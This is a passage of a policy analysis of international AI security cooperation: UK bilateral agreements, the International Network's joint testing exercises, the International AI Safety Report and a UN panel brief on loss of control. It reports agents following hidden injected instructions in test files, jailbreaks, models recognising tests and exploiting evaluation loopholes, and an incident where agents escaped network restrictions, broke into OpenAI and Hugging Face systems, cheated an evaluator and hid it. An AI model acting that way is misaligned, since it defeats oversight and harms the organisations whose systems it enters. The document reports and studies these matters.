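By then the UK had begun to look for other partners. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, explained the policy on 28 April 2026 at the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank. She wanted to work more closely with "middle powers", countries with considerable economic and technical strength but much less than the United States or China. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, Kendall (2026) said that five companies controlled 70% of the world's AI computing power, up from about 60% a year earlier. She thought a country in Britain's position needed leverage and could get it by becoming a partner that others could not do without.

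Kendall proposed to do this by investing jointly in parts of the AI industry where the partners are strong, and by working together on resilience, including AI security. She insisted that none of this would weaken the relationship with Washington.

Most of the partnerships she listed had little to do with testing frontier models. The one with Germany included a £6 million quantum project, the one with Japan covered AI along with cyber security and data, and the one with France was a general "Entente Technologique". Of the countries on her list, she mentioned joint work on AI security only with Canada. Her one dated promise about work with allies was that best practice on evaluating models would be published in July. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) confirms that the Network completed that document on time, but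 it was the work of ten members rather than a bilateral partnership.

Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) makes a similar case for "maximising sovereignty by coalition" and argues that UK AISI gives Britain a standing that money cannot buy. Its main example is software for public services, which governments can build and share. The argument is weaker for frontier AI because middle powers can pool testers and methods, but American and Chinese companies own most of the models they would need to test.

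Some middle powers are also making agreements without the UK. Canada and Norway issued the *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (Government of Canada, 2026) after their ministers met on the sidelines of the New Delhi summit in February 2026.

### Australia, Germany and Norway

Australia made agreements with both Canada and the UK before it had finished setting up its own institute. The Canadian agreement came during a visit by Mark Carney, apparently in early 2026. According to the Australian Government, the two countries would exchange information on risks, tools and evaluations, research ways to reduce the risks of advanced systems, and support recognised guidelines for testing. They had already jointly led the Network's research on AI-generated content.

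Kanishka Narayan and Andrew Charlton, an Australian assistant minister, signed the UK–Australia memorandum in Canberra on 25 May 2026. The institutes would share what they learn about frontier models, including how people could use them to attack or defend computer networks, do joint research and develop best practice for testing. The British announcement, *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, adds that the agreement will "open the door to staff exchanges". The Australian Government's overview does not mention exchanges, so they are probably not yet planned.

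An occasion to use these agreements came in September, when Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website, as Business Standard reported. UK AISI had tested OpenAI's newest model shortly before and could plausibly have helped, but it is not publicly known whether Australia asked for its help.

The UK and Germany issued a joint statement on advanced AI in 2026. They agreed that governments need an expert, up-to-date understanding of what these systems can do (German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce, *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*). Karsten Wildberger, the German digital minister, welcomed the growing number of public institutions that work on AI security and wanted the cooperation to contribute to their wider effort (Government Technology, *UK and Germany to work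 together on AI Security*). This was warmer than Germany's reaction at Bletchley, where it said only that it was taking notice of the new British institute.

The most recent of these texts is the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, which Narayan signed in Oslo on 12 November 2026. It is unusually clear about who would do what. UK AISI and its partner AI Norway would share best practice on security and testing, with the two countries' cyber security agencies handling the cyber side, and one ministry in each country would coordinate. The British coordinator is the business department, although UK AISI now belongs to the Cabinet Office. The statement is much less definite about the work itself, as the ministers "committed to explore" cooperation, subject to available resources.

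### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June 2026 the heads of six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes countries published a joint warning about AI and cyber attacks. Two of the agencies were American (the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency), and Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK had one each. The agency heads expected frontier models to exceed what industry was prepared for, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months".

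In *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), the agencies made five recommendations to company boards and executives: connect fewer systems to the outside world, install security updates faster, deal with outdated systems, restrict who can log in to critical ones, and rehearse the response to an attack. The agencies acknowledged that these steps "are not new". They argued that AI shortens the time between the discovery of a weakness and its use by an attacker, so a company that takes three months to install an update now runs a greater risk than before.

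The advice is sensible, but it creates no new cooperation between governments. The agencies made no commitments to each other, published no test results and did not mention the AI institutes. That month's temporary American ban on foreigners using Anthropic's most capable models also applied to the other four countries, even though they had shared in the warning.

### Working layer, or more announcements?

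The table compares the agreements that involve AI institutes, except those between the UK and Canada. The last column shows each agreement's status in early December 2026.

| Date | Parties | Promised actions | Public evidence of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2024 | UK and United States | Shared testing methods, at least one joint test, research, information; explore staff exchanges | Joint tests of two models in late 2024 |
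| 18 September 2025 | UK and United States | Best practices in measurement and standards; exchange of talent | None; the US suspended implementation in December 2025 |
| Apparently early 2026 | Australia and Canada | Exchange of information, joint research, support for testing guidelines | None since signing; earlier joint work in the Network |
| 25 May 2026 | UK and Australia | Exchange of information, joint research, best practice; possible staff exchanges | None |
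| 2026 | UK and Germany | Closer cooperation to improve the evidence for AI policy | None |
| 12 November 2026 | UK and Norway | Explore cooperation on security, testing and evaluation | None, after less than a month |

Supporters can describe bilateral agreements as a way for officials to carry out what leaders announce at summits, and the UK–US memorandum of 2024 fits this description well. Governments at Bletchley had only planned to share test results, but a year later the UK and the United States had tested models together. Besides the memorandum, their institutes needed willing developers and trained testers, which both countries had and most of their later partners do not. Australia and Canada, by contrast, worked together in the Network first and signed a bilateral agreement afterwards.

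Sceptics can reply that such agreements produce more announcements without adding capacity. None of the texts in the table is known to bring either institute new money or staff. Each one takes up some of UK AISI's time, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that the institute must not overstretch its technical staff. The number of agreements could also grow quickly, since the Network's ten members would need 45 memoranda for every pair to have its own.

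Some of the help UK AISI gives other countries, such as its testing software Inspect, doesn't require an agreement. A memorandum is more useful for sharing things an institute can't publish, such as the details of a dangerous result or an experienced tester's time. Such exchanges may stay secret, so the lack of public results in the table doesn't prove that nothing happened, but ministers would have good reason to announce a joint test.

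The evidence so far mostly supports the sceptics about the 2026 agreements, but it is early. The British and American institutes took about seven and a half months from signing their memorandum to publishing their first joint test. At the same pace, the UK and Australia would publish one in mid-January 2027, and Australia's institute started much later.

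## What does the international network of institutes do?

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects testing institutes and similar government offices from nine countries and the EU. Their experts look for reliable ways to test AI models, so that one institute can understand and use another's results. Between November 2024 and July 2026 they published at least three joint testing exercises and a guide for evaluators. The Network cannot demand access to models or make its members follow its advice. Every model that members have named in a joint exercise was already public.

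### From Bletchley to San Francisco

The Bletchley Declaration promised support for an "internationally inclusive" research network but named no members. On 21 May 2024, a smaller group of governments adopted a more specific plan, the Seoul Statement of Intent, as an annex to the Seoul Declaration. The signatories were the same ten countries and the EU that had backed the Bletchley statement on safety testing.

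The opening paragraph of the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) refers to the testing statement. The Network is therefore based at least as much on the plan for testing models as on the Bletchley Declaration's broader idea of a research network. The Network's purpose, as quoted in CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), was to "accelerate the advancement of the science of AI safety".

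Nine of the eleven signatories of the Seoul Statement became founding members: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK, the United States and the EU. Kenya, the only African member, joined without having signed the statement. The US government confirmed the membership in September 2024, but the governments do not appear to have explained why it differed from the list of signatories. Germany and Italy probably did not join because they had no institutes of their own and the EU's AI Office could represent them.

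Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* noted that China was not a founding member either, although it had attended the Bletchley summit. It is unclear whether anyone invited China. Its own association of AI safety researchers was not formed until February 2025, but the Network had not added China or any other country by July 2026.

### The founding meeting

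The US departments of Commerce and State hosted the first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. The members described the Network as "a forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world", according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*. They chose four areas of work: safety research, best practice for testing, common approaches to tasks such as interpreting test results, and sharing information to include more countries.

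They also agreed that assessments of a model's risks should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, open to many groups, regularly updated and reproducible. These qualities are sensible, but they do not define how much risk is acceptable, so two institutes could meet all six and still disagree about whether a model is safe.

The largest sum announced at the meeting was more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, meaning images, sound, video and text that AI produces. People can use AI this way to commit fraud or create sexual images of children. Governments and foundations promised the money mostly for their own programmes, and none of it was a budget for the Network. It included $3.8 million from the American aid agency USAID, $3 million from the Knight Foundation and $1.8 million a year from South Korea. The published total includes only one year of South Korea's four-year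 pledge, and counting all four years would bring it to almost $17 million.

### How the Network works

The United States was the Network's first chair. The members left its governance, structure and timetable for discussion in San Francisco and do not appear to have published any rules since. The Network has no known secretariat, common budget or voting procedure. The UK has been "Network Coordinator" since December 2025 and has led the work on shared guidance, but the title does not seem to give it any authority over the other members.

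In practice, members appear to decide by consensus. When they published their views on testing in February 2026, they listed the points they agreed on and left the rest as open questions.

The institutes do the work themselves, so the Network's output is limited by how many staff its members can spare. One or two institutes lead each project, and others contribute test questions, analysis or native speakers who can check a translation. They usually meet alongside other events to keep costs down. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025), they met in Vancouver in July 2025. They met again in San Diego that December and in Seoul in July 2026, both times next to large AI research conferences, which made it easy to consult researchers.

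### The joint exercises

| Published | Led by | Models | Languages | Subject of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | 14, in one of three tests | School mathematics, reading comprehension, multilingual ability |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, UK | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | 10, in the main test | Safeguards, cyber attacks |
| July 2025 | Singapore, UK | Not named | 9, in the tests on leaks and fraud | AI agents: leaks of private information, fraud, cyber attacks |

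In November 2024, the pilot showed how easily competent teams can get different results from the same model. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama model on school mathematics problems. All three gave it eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams even used the same examples. Singapore still measured 89.9% correct answers and the United States 96.4% (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

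The teams then shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to how the software picked out the final answer and how much text each team allowed the model to write. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, and the British score was 94.8%.

The teams' scores on the reading test differed because of how they chose to run it, not because of mistakes. Some of the questions can't be answered from the passage, which tests whether a model will invent an answer. The American team refined its instructions, let the model reason before answering and measured a score of 82.7 out of 100. The British and Singaporean teams used basic instructions and measured 73.3 and 77.5.

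Testers should refine the instructions to learn what a determined user could get out of a model, but not to learn what ordinary users will see. Comparing results from the two approaches can be misleading. If the UK had tested one company's model and the United States a competitor's, readers could have mistaken a nine-point difference caused by the testing method for a difference between the models.

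In February 2025, the institutes examined whether safeguards work equally well in ten languages. Members translated over 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore ran all the tests, an AI model graded the answers, and people from the institutes then graded them again.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. On average, the human graders accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were generally slightly weaker outside English. They were weakest against jailbreaks, where at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili.

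The AI grader disagreed with people on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. Most often, the tested model had begun with a warning but then given harmful information, and the grader had accepted the answer because of the warning. An institute that used only automatic grading would probably have overestimated the models' safety.

Even a perfectly translated prompt can test something different in another country. Canada, which assessed the Cantonese answers, found that a prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested whether a model respects copyright, because the poem's copyright had expired there in 2016. Most languages had few human graders, and the reported results come from a single run, so small differences between languages mean little.

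The UK also tested Mistral Large on cyber tasks, some of them from France, with translations by Japan and South Korea. This time the members agreed on their instructions to the model in advance, which sped up the review. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) warned against treating any of the results as evidence that a model was safe to release.

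The most ambitious exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, according to *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Some tasks openly asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file with a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. In the rest, a harmless request was vague or carried a risk that the user had not noticed, so a careful agent would have asked a question or left out private details. The agents used simulated tools, so they could not do real damage.

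One agent passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other about 23%. These rates are low partly because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or, in some cases, if it could not operate its tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. A few agents also identified the test as a simulation, which may have made them more likely to do harm.

Automatic grading was even less reliable than for chat answers. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the two AI graders disagreed with people in about 23% and 28% of cases and were more lenient in most languages.

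For the cyber part, the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two models on 119 hacking exercises, with ten attempts at each. They varied the settings to find which ones testers most need to agree on. Rewording the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools made no significant difference. Nor did doubling the amount of text an agent could process, because the models had already stopped making progress.

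Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, affected only one of the two models. This was Model E according to Seah and colleagues, but Model F according to UK AISI's summary. One of these accounts must be wrong, and an outside reader can't easily tell which.

Repeated attempts mattered more. In the easier set of 79 exercises, each model solved about half on some attempts but not on others, so a single attempt would have been misleading. Uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so small institutes could run five attempts instead of ten, halving the cost and losing little accuracy.

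The American institute led the pilot and contributed to the cyber work in February 2025. It is not listed as a participant in the July exercise, although the testers used its software. The exercise was published a month after the institute became US CAISI, and the reorganisation may explain the institute's absence.

These exercises were mainly for practising methods, unlike the tests of unreleased models that Britain and the United States ran in late 2024 under their memorandum.

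### The new name

The group was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when its members changed the name after meeting in San Diego. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* said the change reflected the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, spoke of building trust, and Adam Beaumont, then interim director of UK AISI, spoke of "rigorous, practical ways of testing advanced AI".

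These statements explain the emphasis on measurement better than they explain the removal of "safety", which MLex reported in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The British and American institutes had dropped the word from their names earlier that year, while those in Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea kept it. The new name may have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in a group that began under Joe Biden.

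The US government's account of the Network changed. In 2024, the government presented it as a way to deal with urgent problems in AI safety. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that US CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It also credits US CAISI with founding the Network, which overstates the institute's role. US CAISI, under its earlier name, was the first chair, but ten countries and the EU had agreed on the plan in Seoul.

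The joint exercises had been about measurement from the start, so the new name describes the members' work fairly well. But the mission has narrowed. The members originally wanted a common understanding of AI risks and how to reduce them. They now describe their purpose as measuring and evaluating the capabilities of advanced AI, which an institute can do without saying whether those capabilities are too dangerous.

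### The guide of July 2026

In February 2026, the members published eight points of agreement and five open questions about testing. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should decide on a test's purpose in advance and report how uncertain their results are. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* promised more detailed guidance later that year, and the first guidance document appeared in time for the Seoul meeting in July.

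*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is a guide for outside organisations that test models. It builds on a draft by NIST and covers tests that software can grade. It advises evaluators to first define what to measure and choose existing tests that measure it, then refine the instructions, start with a small trial and keep complete records of the full run.

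The Network's most specific advice is about how to divide up a test's questions. As a rule of thumb, an evaluator with 200 questions might use four to get to know the model, 150 to try out different instructions and the remaining 46 for the final score. Refining the instructions on the same questions that produce the score will probably inflate it, and the Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

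The guide also draws on the joint exercises, recommending that evaluators record every setting and that people check a sample of the automatic grades. It warns that models may cheat, for instance by looking up answers online, or may behave differently when they recognise a test.

However, the guide doesn't cover tests of agents or safeguards, studies of how much a model helps someone carry out a task, or tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results. An institute would need most of these to judge whether a model could help with weapons or escape human oversight, the severe risks that ministers described in Seoul in 2024.

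The members reasonably chose to cover the tests that a new evaluator is likely to run first, and they refer readers to other guidance on agents. The AI Security Institute says the Network's next guidance will pay particular attention to agents. In July, individual members also published answers to three of the five open questions. France's institute, for example, advised evaluators with little money to ask which decision a test would inform and to begin with light testing. The members have not adopted these answers as a common position.

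### A building block for global cooperation?

One argument for the Network is that it could become a building block for global cooperation on AI. Any future agreement to limit dangerous capabilities would need common measurements, because governments could otherwise reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The Network's record gives the argument some support. All ten members have stayed through changes of government in several capitals, and within 20 months they went from comparing mismatched scores to publishing a common guide. Smaller members also contribute, as Kenya did by writing ten fraud tasks for the agent exercise and providing expertise in Kiswahili.

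Before the San Francisco meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) suggested in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that members work towards consensus on safety practices, particularly companies' safety frameworks. The Network's published guidance up to July 2026 covered how to test models but not what companies should do about the results.

Critics object that the membership is narrow. The Network covers 35 countries if every EU member state is counted, but China and all of Latin America are missing. India, which has announced its own institute and hosted the 2026 summit, is also missing. This falls well short of the "internationally inclusive" network promised at Bletchley. Members can test Chinese models that anyone may download, but they don't get Chinese testers' findings through the Network. However, a small group of friendly governments has advantages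 for technical work. The pilot teams found the fault in Singapore's score by reading each other's code, which would be much harder among governments that distrust one another.

The Network's results are only advisory, but this matters less for research on methods than it would for a verdict on a new model. The greater weakness is that the members have not published such a verdict together. The Network can help a minister get better measurements when deciding how to respond to a dangerous new model, but the minister still needs a national institute with access to that model.

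No common standard binds the members either. The guide lists what evaluators "should" do, and nobody checks whether they do it. It could still gain influence indirectly. The EU's code of practice requires the companies that sign it to show that their tests are valid and reproducible, and the guide explains how evaluators can achieve much of this. Regulators elsewhere could also refer to the guide in their own rules.

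The Network also doesn't give its members the right to test models developed in each other's countries. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked American companies to withhold new models from UK AISI, which coordinates the Network. The United States is also a member, and the Network has no known procedure for settling such a dispute between members.

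## What became of the shared scientific report?

The "State of the Science" report that governments agreed to support at Bletchley has become a series, the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio has led an interim edition, two full editions and two shorter updates since May 2024. This is one of the better-kept Bletchley promises, but the United States did not back the second edition, and as of early December 2026 no government appears to have announced money for a third. Bengio also co-chairs a new United Nations scientific panel, which has a firmer legal basis than the report.

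### The editions so far

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a set of rules from February 2024, planned the first report in two stages, for the spring and the end of the year. The interim edition came out in May 2024, shortly before the Seoul summit, and so met the Bletchley deadline. The full edition came out in January 2025, a few weeks late but in time for the Paris summit. It had nearly 300 pages and 96 contributors, according to *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critique of the report's approach.

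By the autumn of 2025, Bengio thought that one report a year was too slow. He wrote in the foreword to the first "Key Update", *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), published that October, that significant changes could happen within months or even weeks. A second update followed in November, and the second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, two weeks before the New Delhi summit.

The second edition covers fewer subjects than the first. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to concentrate on "emerging risks", those that arise from the most capable systems, and explains that other assessments, including the UN panel's, will deal with the broader concerns. The narrower scope brought the report closer to Bletchley's original focus on frontier risk while governments were moving the summits away from it.

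### Who writes the report, and who has the last word

Under the 2024 rules, Bengio, as chair, makes the final decisions on the report's scope, writers and content, "including wording in the final version", and appoints its senior advisers. More than 30 writers worked with him on the second edition. Drafts went first to outside specialists, then to the senior advisers, civil society groups and companies (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The company reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses.

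Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel, to which each nominates one person. Nominees come from academia, industry and government. In July 2025, according to the UK government's list of members, *International AI Safety Report*, China's nominee was a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Japan's was a Sony executive, and New Zealand's was a ministry's chief science adviser. The rules provide for at least two meetings per report. If the members cannot agree, the chair decides. A nominee who still objects can have the objection noted in a footnote or appendix, but can't remove a finding.

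The secretariat, which organises the work, is mostly British. At the time of the second update, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), eight of its 13 members worked at UK AISI, as did nine of 14 in February 2026. The others worked at Mila, the Montréal institute that Bengio founded. The UK also owns the copyright but does not appear to have published the report's cost.

The chair's authority protects the text from government interference, but it makes the series unusually dependent on one scientist and one host. Bengio also founded the non-profit LawZero, which has an interest in governments taking AI risks seriously. A sceptical government could use this as a reason to discount the report, though it doesn't make the findings wrong, and he shares the writing with people who disagree with him on many points.

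The rules for the International AI Safety Report forbid policy recommendations, so governments with very different policies can support the same account of the evidence. China, the EU and the UK would hardly have agreed on how to regulate frontier models, but all three nominated advisers. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. It leaves the choice to ministers, although its discussion of how to combine several layers of safeguards comes fairly close to advice. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio said that the pace of progress "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers".

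### How the findings changed: cyber attacks

The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 listed cyber attacks among the ways people might misuse general-purpose AI. Its October update warned that new training techniques had created further challenges for cyber security, because models could now reason step by step and work alone for longer.

By February 2026 there was more evidence from real attacks. Criminals and state-associated groups were using AI tools in their operations, and underground marketplaces sold ready-made tools that lowered the skill an attacker needed. An AI agent had also placed in the top 5% of teams in a major cybersecurity competition, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Much of the evidence on real attacks came from AI companies' own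 security teams, who see how customers misuse their models but also choose which cases to publish. Bengio's main example in the Transformer interview was one such case, in which attackers allegedly backed by the Chinese state used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code in late 2025.

The second edition, published in February, dated quickly. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Two months later, in a UK AISI test, Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack that would take a specialist about 20 hours. The figures are not directly comparable, because the tasks differed and Mythos did not succeed reliably. Still, a minister who relied only on the report would have been badly prepared for the capabilities seen in April.

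### How the findings changed: safety tests

The kind of problem found with safety tests changed over time. In January 2025, the International AI Safety Report concluded that tests often miss hazards and can overestimate or underestimate a model's capabilities, "because test conditions differ from the real world". This is a familiar engineering problem that testers can reduce by making tests more realistic.

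In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so that dangerous capabilities "could go undetected before deployment". Making tests more realistic is less effective against this problem, because a model may still recognise a test and change its behaviour. Bengio said that researchers studying models' intermediate reasoning steps had found that the difference in behaviour between tests and real use was not a coincidence.

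Tests still influenced decisions about releases. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because pre-release testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The two findings are compatible because a worrying result is still a good reason for caution, although a reassuring one now proves less than it did, which matters for UK AISI and every other institute that tests models before release.

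### Which governments backed each edition

Thirty countries, the EU and the UN nominated advisers for the interim edition, and the OECD joined them for the first full edition. The 30 countries were the 28 that agreed the Bletchley Declaration, plus Mexico and New Zealand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 countries for the second edition. The United States was no longer among them, while the others, including China and India, stayed.

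The United States withdrew late; in July 2025 a deputy general counsel from its Commerce Department was still listed as an adviser. Bengio said that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to support the final version. Two weeks later it endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, so it was evidently still willing to sign some international texts on AI. It is not publicly known whether the administration objected to the report's content or wanted no part in another international project, having left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement in January 2026.

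The direct effect on the report was small, because researchers from Stanford, Princeton, Berkeley and other American universities still contributed, as did American companies. The political loss is greater, because the government that can most easily act on the findings no longer shares responsibility for them. But even full backing means fairly little. The report states that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it, so governments back the process without promising to accept the conclusions.

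### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote. The panel followed from the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement. It is to assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI every year and present its findings at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new UN forum. It can also write shorter briefs on subjects it chooses, but it cannot set rules or prescribe policy.

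More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 places on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to its *FAQ*. The UN secretary-general drew up the list, taking account of expertise, region, gender and nominations by governments, and the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026. They serve in a personal capacity, must disclose conflicts of interest, and include no more than two people of any nationality. At their first meeting, on 3 March, they elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

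The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, four months after that meeting, and described it as the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The Bletchley series had by then reached its second full edition, so the claim is fair only if "global" refers to the UN's universal membership, or if the claim depends largely on the inclusion of "opportunities".

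Ressa summed up the conclusions as "the pace is not slowing; the power is concentrating; and control is not guaranteed", according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). On concentration, the panel found that the United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. On control, it warned that safety tools often depend on the limited test data that companies disclose, according to Reuters' *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report*. Many countries cannot assess advanced systems themselves.

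Ressa said that the members included a finding only if it had broad scientific support. A critic in Tech Policy Press, an online publication on technology policy, wrote that the report played down disagreements, noting only that "no member endorses every point", although the panel's mandate asks it to document disagreements as well as consensus. The critic also objected that the panel warns about developers assessing their own systems, yet relies heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about what AI can do.

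The first objection is stronger. The Bletchley rules require the writers to state where experts disagree and why, and readers of the UN report would benefit from the same information. The second objection applies to both projects, because neither has a right to see companies' unpublished test results. Until someone has that right, scientists can describe the newest models only from what developers release.

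### The brief on loss of control

On 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, about a security incident at OpenAI. Between May and July, AI agents in the company's cybersecurity training and tests got round network restrictions, communicated between runs that should have been separate, and broke into parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps, according to the brief, which draws on the two companies' disclosures and an investigation by METR.

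The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio named three conditions for it: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. In his view, all three were met together that summer in a real system outside the laboratory.

The brief separates this from ordinary errors caused by a lack of knowledge, which usually decrease as a system becomes more competent. A system that consistently pursues the wrong goal may become more dangerous as its planning improves, because it gets better at reaching that goal. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the panel's view that the agents had pursued a goal "that developers had not assigned", namely cheating on the evaluation.

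The incident also has a more mundane explanation. OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity, which the panel accepts as the immediate lesson. Network isolation, the handling of passwords and other credentials, monitoring and the response all failed, and better practice in any of these areas might have contained the agents. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release, nonetheless states that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". One incident at one company is weak evidence for such a general claim, although the panel notes that researchers have observed misaligned goals elsewhere. The panel is more cautious about the future and does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when one might happen.

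Like the Bletchley report, the brief makes no recommendations. It describes how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage danger, for example through incident reporting and independent scrutiny, and presents these methods as options. The panel argues that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. This is a good argument for sharing reports across borders, a need that the existing institutes do not fully meet because they mostly test individual models.

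### Compared with the climate panel

The United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) observes that people often compare the UN panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The British government drew on the IPCC's practice when it wrote the rules for the Bletchley report. Neither project adopted the IPCC's most distinctive feature, which is that governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus.

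| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | British commission, with a non-binding statement from Bletchley | General Assembly resolution | Decision of two UN bodies in 1988, endorsed by the General Assembly |
| Membership | Chair and the writers he appoints; advisers from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | 40 experts whom the General Assembly appoints | 195 governments, with scientists as authors |
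| Last word on the text | The chair | The panel; no UN approval | Governments, for the summary |
| Speed | Full edition about once a year, with updates | Report once a year, with briefs | Full assessment every five to nine years, with special reports |
| Policy recommendations | No | No | No |

Line-by-line approval is slow and lets a reluctant government weaken a sentence, but governments cannot easily disown a summary their own delegates have accepted. Approval by majority vote would stop a single country from blocking a text. The UN instead left the findings entirely to the experts, which makes sense because AI can change substantially while delegates are still negotiating the text.

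The UN panel is less vulnerable than the Bletchley report to the withdrawal of a single sponsor, because only the General Assembly can abolish the panel, whereas a British minister could end UK support for the report with an announcement. The panel's independence from UN officials is less clear. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, governments wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical support, and were unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. That office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from two other UN agencies, and may also give "substantive support" if the panel asks. The panel insists that the secretariat doesn't direct its scientific work.

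### One report or two?

The first argument for merging the two projects is that they overlap. Bengio leads both, and Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the UN secretariat, is also the UN's nominee to the Bletchley advisory panel. Both groups review much of the same research, and a small foreign ministry has little time to read two long reports and work out why they differ. A merger would also give the Bletchley series the permanent home it lacks, and give countries outside the original 30 a say in who writes it.

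The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, argued for two separate but coordinated reports a year before the UN panel existed. Its researchers thought an independent report could supply technical depth and a UN report could supply political legitimacy. They thought some coordination would help both, but too much "could slow or compromise the independent report" and make the UN process less inclusive.

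Events since then support only part of this argument. The UN panel has not been slow, since it produced its first report in four months and its brief about two months after OpenAI disclosed the incident. But these are short or preliminary, and its first comprehensive report is not due until 2027. The point about depth holds up better. A panel that must cover jobs, human rights, development and scientific benefits every year will have less room to explain how to test a model's safeguards, and the International AI Safety Report narrowed its scope partly to fill that gap.

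Having two reports also means that if political pressure or a lack of money weakened one, governments could still turn to the other. A finding that two separate groups reach is also more convincing than one that a single group repeats. But these benefits depend on the groups being independent, and because the same person leads both, they are less independent than their legal status suggests. Appointing a different chair for the next Bletchley edition would probably do more to make the two reports independent than any formal agreement between them. A merger would be riskier than some duplication, at least until the UN panel has completed a full report.

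### Is there money for a third edition?

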